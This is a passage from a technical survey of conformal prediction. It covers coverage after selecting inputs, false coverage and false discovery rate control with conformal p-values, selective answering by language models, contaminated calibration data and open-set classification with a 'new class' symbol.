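The user can fix this by dropping the calibration picture whose score serves as the flag threshold. The remaining 18 pictures and the new one are then all less strange than the dropped picture, so they are exchangeable. Jin and Ren prove that this works whenever the flag threshold is a quantile of the calibration inputs' scores, if the user calibrates only on inputs strictly on the accepted side of the threshold. A user of conformal p-values can therefore use one calibration set for both stages.

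### When acceptance depends on the rest of the batch

Some systems accept a fixed number of inputs from each batch, for example because a laboratory can test only 60 compounds. Calibrating on accepted examples can then give coverage far below the target. Suppose in-distribution pictures arrive in pairs and the system accepts the less strange picture of each pair. To calibrate the accepted picture's prediction set, the user keeps only the calibration pictures that are no stranger than it. The new picture is then always the strangest in its comparison group. If stranger pictures are also harder to classify, its nonconformity score exceeds all the others, and its set misses the true label unless $\hat q$ is infinite. With 99 calibration pictures and a 90% target, coverage is only 17%.

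*Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2023) solves this by moving the cutoff one rank. The user keeps the calibration pictures that are less strange than the flagged picture of the pair. The accepted picture meets the same condition, and the flagged picture's score doesn't depend on the accepted picture or the calibration pictures, so the comparison is fair again. When the system accepts $K$ inputs, the cutoff is the score of the input ranked $K+1$, counting from the least strange.

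Their guarantee concerns the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of accepted inputs in a batch whose sets miss, counted as zero if the system accepts none. For independent draws from one distribution, it is at most $\alpha_2$ in three situations:

- the flag threshold is fixed in advance;
- the threshold treats calibration and test inputs alike, such as a quantile of both together;
- the system accepts a fixed number or fraction of the batch, and the user moves the cutoff one rank.

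If the number of accepted inputs depends on the calibration data, Bao and colleagues prove only that the rate is close to $\alpha_2$ in large samples, under extra conditions on the distribution.

In the simulations, the model predicts a number, so each prediction set is an interval. The outcome depends linearly on ten measurements and is noisier when its expected value is far from zero. The system accepts inputs with low predictions, either those below a fixed threshold or the 60 lowest of 200. The calibration set has 200 examples, and the target miss rate is 10%.

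| Calibration | Fixed threshold: misses | Mean interval length | Lowest 60: misses | Mean interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, at 10% | 14.7% | 9.9 | 15.3% | 9.9 |
| All examples, at 10% times the share accepted | 4.9% | 14.9 | 4.9% | 15.1 |
| Accepted examples only, at 10% | 9.8% | 11.8 | 9.7% | 12.1 |

The second row uses the correction $\alpha_2(1-\alpha_1)$ again, but replaces $1-\alpha_1$ with the accepted share of the batch. It is safe, but its intervals are about a quarter longer than necessary. In a test on house prices with a 90% target, ordinary intervals covered only 61.5% of the selected houses, and calibrating on selected examples raised coverage to 91.4%.

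Selection can raise coverage as well as lower it. Bao and colleagues also selected drug–protein pairs that a model predicted would bind strongly, and ordinary intervals covered these more often than the target required. Jin and Ren used the same collection of pairs with a different model and different selection rules, and ordinary intervals covered the selected pairs far less often than required, so a user can't safely guess the direction of the error.

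### Testing each calibration example by a swap

Jin and Ren's method, JOMI, replaces these separate remedies with one procedure that works for almost any acceptance rule. Suppose the system has accepted a new input and we want to decide whether to include the label $y$ in its prediction set.

1. Take a calibration example and exchange it with the new input, treating $y$ as the new input's label.
2. Run the acceptance rule again on the exchanged data.
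3. Keep the calibration example if the rule accepts it in the new input's place.
4. After doing this for every calibration example, compute $\hat q$ from those kept, and include $y$ if its score is at most $\hat q$.

In the example with pairs, a calibration picture passes the swap exactly when it is less strange than the flagged picture. This condition gives the cutoff that Bao and colleagues use.

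The guarantee has two conditions. The acceptance rule must ignore the order of the calibration examples, and these examples must be exchangeable with the new one, given the other inputs in the batch. Then

$$1-\alpha_2 \;\le\; P(Y \in C(X) \mid X \text{ accepted}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha_2 + E\!\left[\frac{1}{1+R}\right],$$

where $R$ is the number of examples kept for the true label. The upper bound assumes no ties, and a randomised version has coverage of exactly $1-\alpha_2$. The guarantee can also be conditional on the number of inputs accepted.

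The second condition doesn't restrict the distribution of the other inputs, so a batch can include octopuses and the guarantee still holds for an accepted cat, as long as the octopuses are independent of the cat and the calibration data. Accepted octopuses can still raise the false coverage rate, because it counts each one as a miss.

The main drawback is computation, since the method may have to run the acceptance rule once for every combination of test input, calibration example and label. If the rule doesn't use labels, one run per pair of test input and calibration example is enough, and common rules such as accepting the top $K$ need only a simple cutoff.

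Jin and Ren's main experiment used 41,127 compounds from a screen for activity against HIV. They trained a network on a fifth of the compounds, divided the rest equally between calibration and test, and selected between 20 and 15,000 test compounds with the highest or lowest predicted activity. Over 1,000 runs, ordinary adaptive prediction sets missed the true label too often for the lowest predictions and too rarely for the highest. With a simpler score based on the predicted probability, the pattern reversed. JOMI met its coverage target with both scores.

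They also predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care, using records from MIMIC-IV, and accepted only patients whose prediction interval was at most five days long. These intervals missed the true length of stay more often than the target allowed, and JOMI restored coverage by making them longer.

### Withholding sets that are too large

In the intensive care example, acceptance depends on the prediction set. A classifier can also accept inputs this way, by returning a set only if the set excludes at least one label. This always raises the miss rate, because a set with every label can't miss. If 100 of 1,000 sets miss and 300 contain every label, the miss rate rises from 10% among all the sets to 14.3% among the 700 returned.

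In *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024) choose which inputs to accept and the level of their sets together. The user defines which sets are informative, such as those with at most two labels. For a batch of $N$ inputs, their method InfoSP finds the largest number $r$ such that at least $r$ inputs have informative sets at level $\alpha r/N$. It accepts those inputs and returns their sets at that level. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of choosing among many tests. With $N = 1000$ and $\alpha = 0.10$, accepting 700 inputs means returning sets at level 0.07. About 70 of all 1,000 sets would then miss, which is 10% of the 700 accepted.

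The guarantee is that every returned set is informative and the false coverage rate is at most $\alpha$. It holds when the data are drawn independently from one distribution, and calibrating separately for each class extends it to cases where the class proportions change. Gazin and colleagues illustrate it on CIFAR-10 pictures of birds, cats and dogs with $\alpha = 0.10$. InfoSP makes the sets slightly larger than ordinary ones and returns only those with one or two labels.

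The level becomes very strict when few inputs have informative sets. A second method, InfoSCOP, therefore uses half of the calibration data to first screen out inputs unlikely to have informative sets, and its sets can be smaller than uncorrected ones. Both methods are better suited to withholding ambiguous answers than to flagging OOD inputs, because they require every subset of an informative set to be informative, so an empty set counts as an answer.

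A low false coverage rate is also a weak guarantee for a system that handles one input at a time. Suppose the system accepts 5% of inputs and all their sets miss. For a single input, the false coverage rate is only 5%, because the other 95% of the time there is no set to count. Jin and Ren note that any ordinary conformal set meets the target in this single-input case. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed rule and independent inputs, the false coverage rate equals the miss rate among accepted inputs multiplied by the probability of accepting at least one input in the batch. For a batch of 100 in the same example, that probability is 99.4%, so the two rates are almost equal.

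Solomon and colleagues also look for the most useful sets at a given miss rate. If the label probabilities were known exactly, the best rule would give each possible set $C$ the value

$$\frac{P(Y \in C)}{|C|} - \mu\big(P(Y \notin C) - \alpha\big),$$

and return the set with the highest value, or nothing if all values are negative. The first term rewards small sets that are likely to be right, and $\mu$ is a price on misses. Take a picture with probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for deer, and let $\alpha = 0.10$. If sets can have at most two labels, the best answer is {cat} for $\mu$ below 1/3 and {cat, dog} for $\mu$ between 1/3 and 4. Above 4, the rule withholds the answer. The smallest $\mu$ that meets the miss limit is the best choice. Real label probabilities are only estimates, so the paper adds a calibration step that keeps the false coverage rate within its limit in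 finite samples.

A user who finds the sets too large might keep all the inputs and lower the coverage target, but doing so after seeing the sets invalidates the usual guarantee, as Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023) explain in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*. Their method guarantees coverage at all levels at once with probability $1-\delta$. With 950 calibration examples and $\delta = 0.1$, its simplest form adds about four percentage points to every target, so guaranteeing 90% coverage requires roughly the 94% quantile of the scores.

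### Limiting the error rate of accepted answers

Systems that return a single answer can't make it larger to restore coverage. They can only accept fewer answers, so the acceptance threshold itself has to control the error rate. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, study this problem for language models. The system accepts an answer when its uncertainty score is at most a threshold. If a candidate threshold accepts $m$ calibration answers, of which $b$ are wrong, it passes when

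$$b - \alpha m \le -1, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{b+1}{m} \le \alpha.$$

The method uses the largest threshold that passes. The left side is a sum over accepted answers, which avoids the ratio as the rearrangement in Learn then Test does. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a threshold needs at least 20 accepted answers to pass if none is wrong, and at least 40 if one is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested LEC on question-answering data sets, averaging over 500 random splits. On CommonsenseQA, with a 5% limit on the error rate, 4.97% of the answers accepted from OpenChat-3.5 were wrong. On TriviaQA, with the same limit, LEC accepted 71.9% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-14B. A rule based on exact binomial confidence bounds accepted 62.4%, and one based on Hoeffding's inequality gave no usable threshold. Part of this gain arises because LEC limits the error rate only on average over calibration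 sets, while the confidence bounds are meant to limit it with high probability.

They also let a second model try the questions the first one declines. At a 5% limit on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-3B alone accepted 20.3% of questions, and adding LLaMA-3.1-8B raised this to 33.9%. But LLaMA-3.1-8B alone accepted 33.4%, so most of the gain came from the better model. Calibrating each model separately made the pair exceed the limit. The second model answers only questions the first has declined, so calibrating it on all questions repeats the original mistake of the two-stage pipeline.

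Exchangeability is not enough in general to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below $\alpha$, although the theorem in *LEC* states that it is. Suppose a model gets 11% of questions wrong and its uncertainty score is pure noise. Accepted answers are then wrong 11% of the time at any threshold, so with $\alpha = 0.10$ the rule should never accept anything. But a threshold passes if, for example, the ten calibration answers with the lowest scores are all correct. With a large calibration set, some threshold passes in about 80% of draws, and the accepted answers still have an 11% error rate.

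The rule makes no correction for the number of thresholds it tries. The measured error rates stayed within the limit, probably because the calibration sets were large and the uncertainty scores were informative, which makes a threshold unlikely to pass by chance. A user who needs a proven limit can get one from Learn then Test.

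## Flagging within a batch while limiting false discoveries

LEC limits the share of errors among accepted answers. People who review flagged inputs need a similar limit on the share of flags that are false. A low false flag rate doesn't provide one. Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs contains ten OOD inputs, and the detector has a false flag rate of 5%. It flags about 50 of the 990 in-distribution inputs. Even if it flags all ten OOD inputs, about 83% of its flags are false.

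The false discovery rate (FDR) measures what matters to the reviewer. If the system flags $R$ inputs and $V$ of those flags are false, then

$$\mathrm{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The maximum makes the share zero when there are no flags. A detector that never flags anything therefore has an FDR of zero, so limiting the FDR does not ensure any detection.

The false flag rate that gives a 10% FDR depends on how many OOD inputs the batch contains, which the user doesn't know in advance. In a batch of 1,000 with ten OOD inputs, a detector that finds all ten can raise only about one false flag at that FDR, or 0.1% of the 990 in-distribution inputs. If the batch held 300 OOD inputs and the detector found them all, it could raise 33 false flags, or 4.7% of the other 700.

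### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure, which InfoSP uses to select informative sets, can also set a flagging threshold from the batch. For $m$ inputs and an FDR limit $\alpha$, it works as follows.

1. Compute the conformal p-value of each input, using the same calibration set for all of them.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
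3. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le \alpha k/m$.
4. Flag the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no $k$ qualifies.

Take ten inputs, 199 calibration points and $\alpha = 0.10$. The p-values are multiples of 1/200, and the limit at rank $k$ is $0.01k$.

| Rank $k$ | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | yes |
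| 3 | 0.035 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 | 0.220 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.380 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.510 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.740 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.10 | no |

The fourth p-value is the largest one within its limit, so BH flags the first four inputs, including the third, even though its p-value exceeds its limit. Flagging every input with a p-value up to 0.10 would have added the fifth, while a Bonferroni correction would have flagged only the first.

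The limits come from estimating the share of flags that are false. If the user flags every input with a p-value of at most $t$, the expected number of false flags is at most $mt$. If this flags $k$ inputs, the estimated false share is $mt/k$. At $t = 0.040$ this is $10 \times 0.040/4 = 10\%$, and at $t = 0.075$ it is 15%. BH flags as many inputs as it can while keeping the estimate at or below $\alpha$. This isn't yet a proof, because $k$ also depends on the data. The standard proof assumes independent p-values.

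### P-values that share a calibration set

Conformal p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all use the same calibration scores. If those scores happen to be unusually low, every new input looks stranger by comparison, so all the p-values are too small.

Bates and colleagues calculate that the p-values of two in-distribution inputs have a correlation of exactly $1/(n+2)$ when they share $n$ calibration scores. These scores divide the line into $n+1$ gaps, and an input's p-value depends only on the gap its score falls in. The first input's score splits its gap in two, leaving $n+2$ equally likely places for the second. The second score therefore lands in the same original gap with probability $2/(n+2)$ and in each of the others with probability $1/(n+2)$. This is the same as copying the first gap with probability $1/(n+2)$ and otherwise choosing one of the $n+1$ gaps uniformly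 at random, so the correlation equals the probability of copying.

The correlation between two p-values is only about 0.001 with 1,000 calibration points, but a large batch has many pairs. Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any OOD inputs, therefore fails. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time.

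BH still limits false discoveries because the p-values have a strong form of positive dependence, called positive regression dependence on a subset. If one in-distribution input has a larger p-value, the others are more likely to have large p-values too. If we pool that input's score with the calibration scores, its rank in the pool is independent of the pooled values. For fixed pooled values, a lower rank gives the input a larger p-value and leaves a higher score in the calibration set in place of a lower one. We then compare every other input with calibration scores that are at least as high, so its p-value stays the same or rises.

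With $m_0$ in-distribution inputs in the batch, BH therefore guarantees

$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \alpha\,\frac{m_0}{m} \le \alpha.$$

The proof assumes that no scores are tied and that the in-distribution inputs are independent of one another, of the calibration data and of the OOD inputs. The OOD inputs can depend on each other, as 20 photographs of one octopus would. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) also proves a lower bound on the FDR, which equals the upper bound when $\alpha(n+1)/m$ is a whole number.

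If half the batch is OOD, the bound is only $\alpha/2$, so BH is stricter than necessary. Storey's correction estimates $m_0/m$ from the number of large p-values and raises the level accordingly. This can break FDR control for positively dependent p-values in general, but Bates and colleagues prove that control still holds for conformal p-values.

### The smallest possible p-value

Because no conformal p-value is below $1/(n+1)$, BH can flag $k$ inputs only if

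$$\frac{1}{n+1} \le \frac{\alpha k}{m}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k \ge \frac{m}{\alpha(n+1)}.$$

Flagging a single OOD input among 1,000 at an FDR of 10% requires a p-value of at most $0.10/1000 = 0.0001$, which takes at least 9,999 calibration points. *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design* (2026) applies the same formula to gene editing. It calculates that certifying one guide molecule out of 2,000 at a 10% error rate requires 19,999 validated guides for calibration, but the public collection it considers has ten.

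An OOD input is easier to detect when the batch contains others, because the limit rises with $k$. With 1,000 calibration points, BH flags either at least ten of the 1,000 inputs or none. If there are ten OOD inputs and all score above every calibration point, BH flags them all. If there are only five, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) calculate in *Beyond Validity* that even a perfect score detects them just 3.1% of the time, because at least five in-distribution inputs would also have to get tiny p-values by chance.

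If OOD inputs are a fixed share of the batch, the calibration set doesn't need to grow with the batch. At a share of 1% and $\alpha = 0.10$, 999 calibration points are enough to remove this limit. With 499 points, a bound in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) caps the detection rate at about 20% in very large batches, even for a perfect score.

BH can miss most OOD inputs even when a score separates them well overall, because it depends on the most extreme scores. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated batches of 1,000 inputs, ten of them OOD, with 1,000 calibration points. Their score ranked a random OOD input above a random in-distribution one 99% of the time. At an FDR of 10%, BH found about 10% of the OOD inputs on average, and in 87% of batches it found none. With the same score, a fixed 5% false flag rate would detect about 95% of the OOD inputs but also mistakenly flag about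 50 in-distribution inputs. A reviewer who can check 60 inputs may prefer the fixed rate.

Two detectors can do equally well on the usual measure, how often a detector ranks an OOD input above an in-distribution one, yet detect very different shares of OOD inputs when false discoveries are limited. Hennhöfer and Preisach compared two scores that each ranked the OOD input higher 90% of the time, with 50 OOD inputs per batch. One detected 49.5% of the OOD inputs and the other 0.02%, because only the first ranked many of them above nearly all the in-distribution inputs.

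Whether BH flags an input also depends on the rest of the batch. Another simulation, with 2,500 calibration points, placed the same OOD input, with the same p-value, in different batches. BH flagged it 74.5% of the time when it was the only OOD input in a batch of 25 and 44.7% of the time when it was the only one in a batch of 250. Replacing nine in-distribution inputs in the larger batch with OOD ones raised the rate to 69.9%.

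When BH can't identify individual OOD inputs, it may still be possible to count them. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2024), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, compute a lower confidence bound on the number of OOD inputs in a batch or any part of it. On simulated particle collisions, this bound was much more informative than BH.

### FDR control for one calibration set

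BH's guarantee is again only an average over calibration sets. The adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues, described earlier for single flags, can also limit the FDR for a particular calibration set. The adjustment replaces each p-value $i/(n+1)$ with a number $b_i$. These numbers are chosen so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, flagging every input with a p-value up to $i/(n+1)$ flags at most a fraction $b_i$ of in-distribution inputs in the long run, for every $i$ at once. Once the calibration set is fixed, the adjusted p-values of the in-distribution inputs are independent, so the ordinary BH proof applies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a user's own calibration set therefore gives an FDR of at most $\alpha$.

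The adjustment raises the smallest p-values by the largest proportion, and BH relies on those to flag inputs. With 1,000 calibration points and $\delta = 0.1$, one version raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. In a batch of 1,000 inputs at $\alpha = 0.10$, BH can then flag inputs only if it flags at least 46, compared with at least ten without the adjustment.

Bates and colleagues compared both kinds of p-value on benchmark data, with the FDR limited to 20%. A tenth of each test batch was OOD, and the score came from an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector. The last two columns give the FDR that one simulated user in ten exceeded.

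| Data | Detection rate, ordinary | Detection rate, adjusted | High-end FDR, ordinary | High-end FDR, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| Credit card fraud | 67.9% | 61.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% |
| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% | 26.6% | 17.3% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% | 28.6% | 17.0% |
| ALOI (images of objects) | 0% | 0% | 4.8% | 0% |

The adjustment reduces power only slightly when the OOD inputs are easy to detect, but it eliminates most of it when they are hard to detect. On the ALOI data, both versions satisfy the FDR limit but detect no OOD inputs.

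The adjustment lowers the detection rate less when there is more calibration data. In a simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach, it cut the detection rate from 55.7% to 0.1% with 1,000 calibration points, but only from 60.8% to 48.1% with 5,000. Without the adjustment, 31% of the 1,000-point calibration sets gave an FDR above the 10% limit.

Even an FDR guarantee for one calibration set limits only the average share of false discoveries across batches, and the share in a single batch can be much higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead develops simultaneous upper bounds on the share itself.

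### MMDCP: a distance score for flags and labels

All these methods need calibration data that were not used to train the score, and these are hard to spare when data are scarce. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) tested BH on batches of 200 with ten OOD items, using half of the reference data to fit a distance score and half to calibrate it. At an FDR of 10%, the detection rate was 33.6% with 2,000 reference examples but only 3.8% with 400. With 400 examples, there were 200 calibration points, so BH could flag either no items or at least ten.

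Lin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *MMDCP*, avoid the split by using every labelled example both to fit the score and to calibrate it. Like BCOPS, their method, Modified Mahalanobis Distance Conformal Prediction, flags an input when its prediction set is empty. The score for class $k$ is the squared distance from the centre of the class, with each of the $p$ measurements scaled by its own variance:

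$$\hat s_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{(x_j - \hat\mu_{kj})^2}{\hat\sigma_{kj}^2}.$$

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between measurements. Ignoring these correlations makes the score usable when there are more measurements than examples, but the score then can't distinguish some unusual combinations from ordinary ones. If height and weight normally rise together, a tall person whose weight is far below average gets the same score as an equally tall person whose weight is equally far above average.

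For each class, the method uses the $n_k$ examples of that class to compute a conformal p-value for every test input. It then runs the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure across the batch and removes that class's label from the inputs that BH rejects.

Using the same examples twice breaks the rank proof. The class centre comes from the labelled examples and not from the new input, so the labelled examples tend to lie slightly closer to it. A new input's p-value is then slightly too small. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are not exchangeable. They prove coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for an idealised version that knows the true means and variances, and then bound the difference between its p-value $p_{ok}$ and the real one $\hat p_k$:

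$$P\left(|p_{ok} - \hat p_k| \ge t_k\right) \le 2n_k^{-a}, \qquad t_k = 4\left(\sqrt a + \tfrac{2a}{3}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_k}{n_k}}, \quad a \ge 2.$$

The theorem assumes bounded measurements, variances that stay away from zero and limits on the correlations. From it, Lin and colleagues conclude that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for sufficiently large $n_k$. But the two results together only give

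$$P(\hat p_k \le \alpha) \le \alpha + t_k + 2n_k^{-a},$$

so the proven coverage approaches $1-\alpha$ without necessarily reaching it. The bound is also very loose. With 1,000 examples per class and $a = 2$, $t_k$ is 0.91, which is almost no restriction on two numbers between 0 and 1. Reducing $t_k$ to 0.01 would take about 20 million examples per class.

The coverage claim applies to all inputs of class $k$, both accepted and flagged. As shown earlier, coverage among accepted inputs is at least as high as overall coverage, because flagged inputs get empty sets, which never contain the true label. But if the overall guarantee falls short of the target level, the guarantee for accepted inputs does too.

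### What SCW-FDR counts

Lin and colleagues also limit a new error rate, the summarised class-wise FDR. Let $R_k$ be the set of test inputs that lose the label $k$, and $T_0^k$ the set of test inputs that truly belong to class $k$. Then

$$\text{SCW-FDR} = E\left[\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} |R_k \cap T_0^k|}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(1, |R_k|)}\right].$$

They state that this is at most $\alpha$ for large enough $n_k$, because a similar limit holds for each class. They also prove that it never exceeds a "global FDR", which has the same numerator but $\max(1, \sum_k |R_k|)$ as its denominator.

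Both rates count removed labels, not flagged inputs. Removing "cat" from a picture of a dog counts as a correct discovery, even though it doesn't flag the picture. Such removals are so common that they can make the rate very small.

The main simulation had four known classes, 1,000 measurements per input and 1,000 training examples per class. A test batch contained 750 in-distribution and 250 OOD inputs, and $\alpha$ was 0.05. A perfect method would remove all four labels from each OOD input and three from each in-distribution input, a total of 3,250. Measured coverage was 95.0%, so MMDCP also removed the correct label from about 37 in-distribution inputs, which is about 1.1% of all removals. But if all 37 ended with empty sets, there were about 287 flags, of which 13% were false. The measured share of false flags was 12.9%, so nearly all the misses must have been empty sets. Coverage among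 accepted inputs was therefore close to 100%.

The table compares MMDCP with BCOPS using random forests. It covers the simulation, 199 wheat seeds of three varieties, and 600 synthetic time series of six types.

| Data | Method | SCW-FDR | False share of flags | Detection rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | BCOPS | 0.9% | 11.7% | 87.8% | 96.0% |
| Simulation | MMDCP | 0.9% | 12.9% | 100% | 95.0% |
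| Wheat seeds | BCOPS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wheat seeds | MMDCP | 1.1% | 2.3% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Time series | BCOPS | 0.5% | 19.2% | 21.4% | 97.5% |
| Time series | MMDCP | 1.0% | 11.4% | 100% | 94.5% |

More than 5% of MMDCP's flags are false on two of the three data sets, although SCW-FDR is far below 5% on all three. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the methods fail to control the ordinary FDR in the simulation.

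The detection rates are impressive, but they make the method look better than it is. The OOD inputs in the simulation mainly have a larger spread than the known classes, which a sum of squared distances detects easily. On the wheat seeds, BCOPS had too little data to flag anything. Training on 70% of the seeds leaves about 46 per variety, and BCOPS calibrates on half of those. With 23 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, its rule keeps every label for every input. BCOPS's failure here does show the advantage of not splitting a small data set.

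A user who needs a guaranteed limit on the false discovery rate can run the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure on one p-value per input, as Bates and colleagues do. JOMI can then calibrate the prediction sets for the accepted inputs, since it allows acceptance rules that depend on the whole batch.

### OOD examples in the calibration data

So far the calibration data have been purely in-distribution, but a bank's file of legitimate transactions may well contain some undetected fraud. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that this usually makes a detector too cautious. Suppose the calibration set has $n_0$ in-distribution and $n_1$ OOD examples. Let $G$ be the expected share of the OOD examples that score no higher than the flagging threshold. The false flag rate is then at most

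$$\alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1 - \alpha - G).$$

With 950 in-distribution examples, 50 OOD examples and $\alpha = 0.10$, the bound is 5.3%, about half the nominal rate, when all 50 OOD examples score above the threshold ($G = 0$). If the detector fails and all 50 score below the threshold ($G = 1$), the bound is 10.5%, so contamination at this level can raise the false flag rate only slightly above the nominal rate.

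The loss of detection can be much larger, especially at small $\alpha$. Suppose the score separates the two groups perfectly and new OOD inputs resemble the 50 hidden ones. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the detector flags an input only if at most 19 calibration examples score as high. A new OOD input must therefore rank in the top 20 of 51 when grouped with the hidden ones, which happens 39% of the time. With clean calibration data, the detection rate would be 100%. BH often requires even smaller p-values, so it can lose more detections.

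These results assume that only the calibration set is contaminated. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) warns that the false flag rate can exceed $\alpha$ if OOD examples are also in the data used to train the score, tend to have low scores, or were chosen by an adversary.

Deleting the highest calibration scores can cause too many false flags, because some of those scores belong to in-distribution examples. If a user deletes the top 50 scores from a clean calibration set of 1,000, a detector with $\alpha = 0.05$ has a false flag rate of 9.7%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person label the highest-scoring examples, perhaps 50, and delete only those that are OOD. They prove that this approximately preserves the limit on false flags under certain conditions, even if some OOD examples remain. In their experiments on real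 data, the method increased detection most when $\alpha$ was small and the calibration set contained few OOD examples.

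## Letting the prediction set answer "a class not seen before"

New classes can also come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose a camera at the entrance of a building photographs every visitor, and staff have named the person in $n$ of the photos. Some of tomorrow's visitors will be people who aren't in those photos, but that doesn't make them outliers. If visitors arrive independently, old and new photos are still exchangeable, even though the number of possible names is unlimited. BCOPS, by contrast, allows its unseen classes to have any distribution.

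Exchangeability makes it possible to guarantee coverage for all inputs, including those from new classes. The prediction set must be allowed to contain an extra symbol, a "joker" that stands for every label absent from the data. A set covers an input from a new class if it contains the joker. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) develop such a method, called conformal Good–Turing classification, in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*.

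Without the joker, which stands for "a class not seen before", a prediction set can contain only labels already in the data, so its coverage can't exceed one minus the probability that the next label is new. In one standard model with infinitely many possible labels, that probability is $\theta/(\theta+n)$ after $n$ examples, where $\theta$ controls how varied the labels are. If $\theta = n = 100$, the next label is new half the time, so sets without the joker cover at most 50%, even with a 90% target.

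### The Good–Turing identity

The chance of a new label follows from exchangeability alone. Let $S$ be the number of labels that occur exactly once among all $n+1$ examples, including the new one. The last label is new exactly when it is one of these. Each of the $n+1$ positions is equally likely to hold a label that occurs once, and these $n+1$ equal probabilities add up to the expected value of $S$. Therefore

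$$P(\text{the next label is new}) = \frac{E[S]}{n+1}.$$

For example, suppose the four names Ana, Ana, Ben and Eve arrive in random order. The last name is new if it is Ben or Eve, which happens with probability 2/4.

The last label is unknown, so the usual estimate of the chance that it is new is $M_1/n$, where $M_1$ is the number of labels that occur once among the $n$ known ones. If 50 names occur once in 1,000 labelled photos, about 5% of new photos should show a new person. *Forking* (2026) notes that this ratio is strictly an unbiased estimate of the chance of a new label after $n-1$ draws, rather than $n$. Xie and colleagues use $(M_1+1)/(n+1)$, which is 5.1% here. One more example can add at most one label that occurs once, so this version is never too low on average.

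More data lowers the chance of a new label. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), which applies these estimates to generative models, gives the reduction as $2M_2/n^2$ for each additional example, where $M_2$ is the number of labels seen twice. If 40 names occur twice, labelling another 100 photos would reduce the chance from 5% to about 4.2%.

The estimate fails when examples arrive in groups. The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* cites animals in herds or flocks. If the camera takes ten photos of each visitor in a row, almost no name occurs only once, and the estimate is near zero no matter how many people have yet to be photographed.

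### A p-value for "this label is new"

The estimate is the same for every photo, but some photos look more like a regular visitor than others. Let $r(x)$ be a familiarity score that is high when $x$ resembles examples whose labels occur at least twice. Xie and colleagues compare the new input only with the examples whose labels occur once:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : y_i \text{ occurs once and } r(x_i) \ge r(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

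The hypothesis under test is that the label is new, so a small p-value is evidence that the label is already known. A test for outliers uses the opposite hypothesis.

If the label is new, it is one of the $S$ labels that occur once among all $n+1$ examples, and each of these examples was equally likely to come last. Without ties, the new input's rank among them is therefore equally likely to be anything from 1 to $S$. Let $v$ be $u(n+1)$ rounded down. Then

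$$P(\text{label new and } p_{\text{new}} \le u) = E\left[\frac{S}{n+1}\cdot\frac{\min(v,S)}{S}\right] \le \frac{v}{n+1} \le u.$$

The score must not depend on which of the $S$ examples came last. Training it only on labels that occur at least twice ensures this. The experiments use the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours.

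The inequality limits the chance that a label is new and its p-value is small, but not the chance that the p-value is small when the label is new. With 1,000 photos, 50 names that occur once and a limit of $u = 0.02$, the system drops the joker when the rank is at most 20. A new person's photo has a rank between 1 and 51, so the system drops the joker for 20/51, or 39%, of new people. Since only about 5% of photos show new people, this happens for about 2% of all photos, which is consistent with the limit.

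A better familiarity score doesn't change the 39%. It reduces the number of known people whose sets contain an unnecessary joker.

### Dividing the error budget

A second p-value, $p_{\text{seen}}$, tests the hypothesis that the label is already in the data. It combines one test for each possible number $k$ of earlier occurrences. If the label has occurred $k$ times before, it occurs $k+1$ times among all $n+1$ examples. The share of examples with such labels, $(k+1)(M_{k+1}+1)/(n+1)$, is a valid p-value for that case, by the same argument as before. The method divides each p-value by a fixed weight, where the weights sum to at most one, and takes the largest result. This test has power only when very rare labels dominate the data.

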